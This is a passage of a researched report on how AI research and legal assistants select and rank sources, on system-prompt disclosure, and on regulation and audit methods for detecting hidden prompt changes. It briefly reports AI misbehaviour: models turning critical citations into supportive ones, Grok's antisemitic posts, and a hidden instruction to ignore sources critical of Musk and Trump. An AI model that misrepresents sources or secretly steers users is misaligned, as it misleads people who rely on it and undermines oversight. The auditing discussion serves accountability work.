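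Asta cited little-known papers as well as famous ones. About a fifth of its references in the first round had more than 100 citations, and about a tenth had none. The institute also publishes usage data, which in late 2025 covered roughly 4 million citations to 2 million publications, an average of two each. Because people ask Asta about everything from medicine to agriculture, this low average can hide heavy concentration within each subject. The data are public, so somebody could check by grouping the citations by topic.

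*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarises audits in which general AI search engines drew their news citations from a small number of outlets and strongly favoured independent media over companies' own pages. Ordinary search rankings do not reliably predict what these engines cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) mentions a study of 55,393 trending searches in which nearly 30 per cent of the sites that Google's AI Overviews cited did not appear in the matching ordinary results.

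The audits also found that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini use substantially different sources, although Google makes all three. Differences in retrieval could reduce the agreement between models, because two assistants with the same preferences will cite different papers if they search different collections. Nobody has measured how much of the shared preference remains in complete products. Running the 120-paper experiment on several commercial assistants, with their own search engines turned on, would give a first estimate.

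### Fewer critical citations

Models also differ from human authors in what they write about a source. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology. Given the sentences before and after each gap, six models suggested real papers to cite and wrote a replacement sentence. Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it.

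Human authors contrasted their work with the source, or disagreed with it, in 19 per cent of these sentences, compared with 11 to 17 per cent for the models. Where the human had written a contrasting sentence, the model wrote a supportive one 12 to 31 per cent of the time, while the opposite change was rare. Live web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's tone.

Part of this gap comes from the task, since an author knows that she disagrees with a rival, but the two neighbouring sentences given to a model may not show it. But that would explain extra neutral sentences better than extra praise, and five of the six models wrote more supportive sentences than the human authors did. In practice, a scientist would probably tell the assistant what she thinks of the rival paper, and she can also edit the draft. The risk is greater when she hasn't read the paper and relies on the assistant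 to tell her whether anyone disputes it.

The models also tended to choose famous papers, just as legal search engines tend to choose famous cases. The gap in citation counts was largest in sentences that supported a source, where some models picked papers with around four times as many citations as the human authors' choices. In sentences that drew a contrast, the models cited work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors' choices. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent papers, so the direction of any age bias seems to depend on the task.

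Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for the models. This difference is arguably an improvement, because someone outside an author's circle may have a better chance of being cited by a model.

### Has science become narrower?

The fear that a new research tool will narrow science is older than language models. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported in *Science* that as more journal issues went online, researchers cited newer articles and fewer different ones. A year later Vincent Larivière and colleagues disputed this, using a century of data in which citations had spread over more papers. The two results could both be true, since other factors may have increased the overall spread while online access reduced it.

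Evans also co-wrote the best-known recent study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out papers that apply AI methods from 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't. To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how much of that space samples of equal size covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another.

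These figures are weak evidence about AI research assistants. The study covers papers from 1980 onwards, and "AI" in it mostly means methods for analysing data, such as neural networks that classify images. Hao and colleagues think scientists who use these methods move towards subjects with plenty of data, which has nothing to do with how they find papers. The 4.63 per cent is also a difference between two groups of papers, not a measured decline in science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and papers that share a method may lie closer together partly because they share its vocabulary.

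Among the AI papers in the study, the top 22 per cent received 80 per cent of all citations. Human authors had therefore produced far more inequality than the models did when choosing ten papers from thirty in the 120-paper experiment, though that experiment deliberately left out the most and least famous papers. It does not show whether models would add to the existing inequality or replace some of it with a milder kind.

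Evidence from actual use points towards more variety. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used arXiv's records of 246 million views and downloads to study what happened when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with readers from Google, those from Bing began to open books 26 per cent more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing changed their references in the same direction, citing work about four and a half months newer, with no sign of a shift towards famous papers.

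The researchers warn that they have not established cause, because scientists decided for themselves whether to use a language model. Their data also end in June 2024, before deep research tools arrived. Still, their findings are better evidence about practice than any of the laboratory experiments, and they count against the simple fear that AI leads everyone to cite the classics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for several changes since 2022, including a loss of topic diversity within disciplines, and concluded overall that language models had not yet transformed science.

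Kusumegi and colleagues could be right about variety even if models share a preference. They measured the age and fame of what people read and cited. The models in the 120-paper experiment had no information about either, and they shared a preference for a certain kind of content. Scientists could all move from famous papers to the same less famous ones. To detect that, a researcher would have to check whether the reference lists of people working on the same topic overlap more among those who use AI.

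### A preference that nobody chose

West's editors chose where to file a case, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic chose to have reviews of knowledge distillation pass over 3D detection. The preference probably came from the text the models learned from, and perhaps also from how their makers trained them to answer. An investigator would find no payment, as at Practice Fusion, no penalty in the code, as in the airlines' systems, and no instruction in a system prompt.

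Dissatisfied users also have fewer alternatives. A Kansas lawyer who disliked West's headings could try Hatcher's Digest or a treatise, but a scientist who switches from GPT to Gemini gets a model that cites much the same kinds of papers.

The makers do control how many papers an assistant may cite, and the models' preference disappeared when the researchers removed the limit. A developer could have the assistant list every relevant paper it finds and discuss a random selection of those that seem equally useful. But a busy reader choosing from a list of 27 papers may favour whatever comes first, as economists did with the NBER's email. The developer could instead instruct the model to include more applied work. That would be a traditional editorial choice, and someone would have to decide how much applied work a good review should contain.

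## Disclosure and audit rules for AI assistants

If a developer told an AI research assistant to cite more applied work, users could judge that choice only if they knew about it, and most AI companies don't let users read such instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that, of nine leading developers, only Anthropic and xAI had published the system prompts of their deployed models, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese companies had published none. The institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which did not cover Mistral, found the same division in November 2025.

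### What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and phone apps since August 2024, and it keeps dated older versions online. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, maintains a public record of every change, using software that checks the prompts daily. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer prompt names three websites, DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki, where Claude can send people who ask about taking illegal drugs. Willison searched the record and found no earlier prompt with a web address outside Anthropic's own sites. Choosing these sites is an editorial decision, and because the prompt is public, anyone who thinks Claude should refer people to a different site can object.

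Anthropic does not publish the instructions that matter most for research. According to its *System prompts*, it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and Claude uses that version in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic keeps private, so a scientist who asks Claude to find papers online can't read the instructions it follows while searching.

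Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, and its reply described extra blocks of instructions for particular tools, including guidelines on web search and citation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic's published prompts also don't cover Claude Code, its programming tool, or products that other companies build on Claude, such as a legal assistant with its own prompt. According to The Decoder, an employee said Anthropic cut 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt, but outsiders have no official text showing what was removed.

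xAI publishes prompts for several versions of Grok, including the one that replies to posts on X. When Future of Life Institute checked, though, the latest update was from December 2025. xAI had been updating the collection by hand, and Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 appeared nowhere in the published history. A company can therefore publish a prompt in good faith and still run a different one. In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He may have discounted xAI's collection because it was out of date.

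OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words that describes how it wants its models to behave. It released six dated versions between May 2024 and December 2025. Anthropic's constitution has a similar purpose. Outsiders can use these documents to compare a model's behaviour with its maker's intentions, but the documents guide training and do not show which websites an assistant currently prefers.

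In August 2026 the public learned from a marketing company, rather than from OpenAI, that ChatGPT had changed how it selected sources. The company, Promptwatch, helps businesses appear in chatbots' answers and tracks the searches ChatGPT makes in response to a set of questions. For weeks ChatGPT had restricted at most about 0.5 per cent of these searches to a named website. On 8 August the share jumped to 16–17 per cent, and ten days later Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit. Willison (2026) tried and failed to find out whether OpenAI had added an instruction about Reddit. OpenAI had announced only that answers would be more focused and more reliable with facts, and the change may well have improved them.

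### What users want to see

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts and showed them real examples. Sixty-eight per cent definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21 per cent wanted it in certain situations. One participant wanted to see the prompt when an assistant gives legal, medical or financial guidance. When asked what companies should show them, participants chose the full prompt only 27 per cent of the time and a summary 23 per cent.

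Seventy-three per cent also thought security risks were a valid objection to publishing prompts, and 57 per cent thought the same about misuse.

The survey probably overstates how many people would read a prompt, because asking for information in a survey takes no effort and 44 per cent of the participants used AI at least daily. American officials have argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions of predictive tools in their software. But publication can work with very few readers. Willison's comparison lets people who would never read Claude's full prompt easily spot a change in it.

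Participants' preferences would be a poor guide to what a research tool should disclose. They were least interested in instructions about "deployment and operation", which made up 8 per cent of their topic choices, compared with about 20 per cent each for safety rules and response quality. That category includes instructions about which tools a model can use, and a research assistant's tools help determine which sources it reads.

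### The American purchasing order

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay to shut the system down.

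The exception for judgments that users can see makes this partly a disclosure rule. A vendor may comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, material for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can ask for more detail when needed. This information goes to the buyer, so a lawyer in private practice may never see it.

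The order can cover instructions to an assistant, and also selection, summary and ranking if a developer has made them serve an ideology. It doesn't address commercial steering or unintended preferences. Its exception might even have permitted the instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, because users could read that instruction.

Neutrality is also hard to define. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that the law can supply a standard for measuring bias in a decision such as hiring, but that no standard exists for the general use of a language model. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, in which 82 per cent of the papers had no working definition of bias. An agency that has to judge neutrality without an agreed standard may fall back on the political views of its leaders.

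The order creates a risk of government pressure on content. It applies only to federal purchases, and any buyer may specify what it wants. But a company that sells one model to everybody may find it cheapest to change that model for everybody. A later administration could also use the same contract terms to discourage different views.

Murray-Rust and colleagues would prefer developers to state the position a system works from rather than claim it has none. A legal research company could do this quite easily, for example by telling lawyers that its ranking gives weight to citation counts and therefore favours established arguments.

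### European duties on ranking and access

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers "recommender systems", the software that suggests or orders content on online platforms. Since February 2024, platforms run by all but the smallest companies have had to explain in plain language the main criteria these systems use and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several orderings, it must let users switch between them easily.

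The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties once the European Commission designates them. They must offer at least one way of ordering content that doesn't rely on a profile of the user, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to internal data for studying those risks. Detailed rules for requesting this data took effect in October 2025.

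Most professional research tools fall outside these rules. The act defines a platform as a service that publishes what its users post and a search engine as one that in principle searches all websites, and Westlaw does neither. ChatGPT's search feature is more likely to be covered. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. An assistant inside a designated platform can also fall under the act through that platform, as Grok does through X.

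A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings, the relative importance of each, and whether anyone can pay for a better position. They need not reveal their algorithms or anything that would help people manipulate the results. These exemptions address two common objections to disclosure, but a general description may not let a lawyer work out why one case ranked above another. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

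EU consumer law goes further on payment and prohibits undisclosed paid placement in product search results. But it only protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would not help a lawyer doing research for a client.

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow its safety chapter must report to the Commission's AI Office on their most powerful models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report must state the principles a model should follow, how it should weigh conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse, and must include the system prompt.

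Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the code by June 2026, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined. OpenAI and Google have therefore promised to give officials a text that they don't show their users. This protects trade secrets and makes it harder for people to get around safety rules, but it relies on officials to notice a subtle preference about sources. It also doesn't cover the instructions that a legal or medical company adds to another company's model.

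The AI Act also classes as high-risk any system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. Its makers will have to document how it works, explain its limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. A tool only for lawyers is not in this category, even if judges read briefs that cite the cases it finds. The distinction makes some sense, because nobody can respond to a source that a judge consults alone. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months.

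### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in hidden instructions without seeing them. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether a service was using a particular system prompt. The auditor asks an assistant a fixed set of questions, each several times, and repeats the process at a later date. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the lists for each date, then compares the two averages using the formula that Thompson and colleagues used to compare Wikipedia articles with Irish judgments. The score, $s$, is 1 if the averages match.

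A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so $s$ will fall slightly below 1 even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, the software pools the early and late answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates $s$. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produce groups at least as different as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the assistant has changed.

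Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by running models with a neutral prompt and then a slanted one. They also ran some comparisons without changing the prompt, to count false alarms. The first two rows combine results for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Change to the prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, which the model must not mention | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
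| A conservative Christian outlook, added to Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most encouraging, because the questions were about politics in general rather than the theory. The Grok result shows that the test can work with a long, realistic prompt, but all 37 detections involved the same edited version. The other prompts were very short, so a sentence that gives a model a new worldview was a large change. One line about sources in a prompt of several thousand words might be much harder to detect.

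Regular monitoring would also produce many false alarms. An auditor who tested 20 topics every week would run 1,040 tests a year and, at the 5 per cent threshold, could expect about 52 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more small changes. Even a correct alarm may be trivial. Levin and colleagues found that a typing error in a prompt could set off the test. Someone still has to read the answers to find out what changed and whether it matters.

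The test needs a baseline from before the change, so an assistant that has favoured its owner since launch would pass every time. The test would also miss the preference that language models seem to share for papers on core methods, unless that preference changed. The questions must cover the subject the change affects, since an instruction about one painkiller is unlikely to affect answers about contract law. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, not changes to a model's training or to the sources it retrieves.

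The original version of the test could help check whether a published prompt is the one in use. Anyone can run Anthropic's published prompt on the same Claude model through the API and compare the answers with those on the website. At present the test might show a mismatch even if Anthropic had been honest, because the website adds instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. If companies had to publish complete prompts, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence that the published prompt isn't the one in use.

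For a research assistant, it would be easier to interpret a change in citations than a change in average meaning. Suppose an assistant cites a certain case in 60 per cent of its answers to one question, and an auditor wants to know if that falls to 40 per cent. With the same 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real fall of that size, the number of answers she needs from each date is roughly

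$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times 0.4+0.4\times 0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

At ten minutes each, 94 reports take about sixteen hours of computer time. A law library could do that for a few dozen questions, but a lawyer working alone probably could not. Subscription terms might also forbid automated use, so giving researchers a right of access would help more here than another general description of the ranking.

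Because such an audit measures results, it can detect the effects of all five editorial choices, but it can't show which choice caused an effect or whether anyone intended it.

### Complete prompts and change logs

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* calls for companies to publish their prompts and specifications. Its main concern is that an assistant could steer people towards its owner's opinions in ways that are hard to identify, and it argues that full transparency would keep companies from trying. That seems too optimistic, because publishing the prompt reveals only the assistant's written instructions, and a company could still favour a source through ranking or training. Those methods take more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, though, and more employees would probably know about them.

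Anthropic's example weakens the claim that a general chatbot's core prompt must stay secret for commercial reasons. The maker of a specialised legal assistant may have a better case, since it adds less to the underlying model and its instructions may be a larger part of what it sells. Manipulation is a more serious concern, but it applies to assistants that search the web rather than case law. If a published prompt instructed a model to prefer pages with certain features, companies like Promptwatch could advise their clients to add those features.

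A change log would reveal less but could cover more, since it could record the date of a change to any of the five editorial choices. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes one such change, a halt in the editing process of xAI's machine-written encyclopedia that readers were not told about.

Companies adjust their software constantly, so if they had to disclose every change, they would bury important changes among trivial ones. One solution would be to publish a set of test questions and require companies to log any change that alters more than, say, a tenth of the citations in the answers. Companies might tune their products to those questions, so an auditor would need to keep some questions secret.

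### Paid placement and the choice of ranking

A duty to disclose payment can cover selection, summary, ranking and instruction, but only where somebody has paid. The experiment with a bookselling chatbot suggests that labels alone would probably do little. For professional tools, a ban on payment for position would be simpler and stronger. Like the neutral display rule for airlines, it would not require a regulator to decide which source is best.

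In the United States, rules on ranking also raise free-speech questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A company could argue that it does the same when it lists cases or summarizes the law. A statute that dictated the order of results would therefore face a serious challenge. A statute that required companies to disclose when a publisher paid for its position would be safer, because American courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts in commerce.

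Another option is to let users adjust the ranking, as Fastcase did by letting lawyers change the weights. In an AI assistant, a lawyer might choose whether to rank leading, recent or rarely cited cases first, and the software would apply that choice before the model wrote its summary. This would let users influence the ranking and, if the setting also changes the prompt, the model's instructions. It can't add cases missing from the database. The company still decides which options to offer and which is the default, and many users will never change the default.

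In the system-prompt survey, 79 per cent of participants wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8 per cent wanted unrestricted editing. More chose to set preferences (20 per cent) or pick from ready-made options (15 per cent). A few well-explained settings would suit participants better than sixteen adjustable weights. Lawyers could use such settings to find only what helps their side, but their opponents would have the same settings.

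### Publicly funded tools

A public body could build its own research assistant and publish its collection, headings, summaries, ranking and prompt. This is the only proposal here that would open all five choices to inspection. Harvard's scans have already made millions of American decisions free to copy, though without recent headnotes, so a public legal assistant could start with those. It would still need new decisions, staff to check its summaries, and a language model. If the public body rented that model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the assistant would also have preferences from the model's training, which publishing the prompt would not reveal.

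Public money also brings back the risk of government pressure. A ministry that pays for an AI legal assistant may dislike how prominently it displays rulings against the ministry, and a health department may want its own guidelines to come first. An independent board and several years of guaranteed funding would reduce that risk. England's *Law Reports* offer a partial precedent, since a council of the legal profession chooses their cases, rather than a ministry or a commercial publisher.

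A public tool could be useful without replacing Westlaw. If it searched the same decisions with a published ranking, lawyers and auditors could run the same search on both and see which cases only one of them returned. The differences would not prove either ranking wrong, but they would give a lawyer specific cases to read before relying on Westlaw's results.
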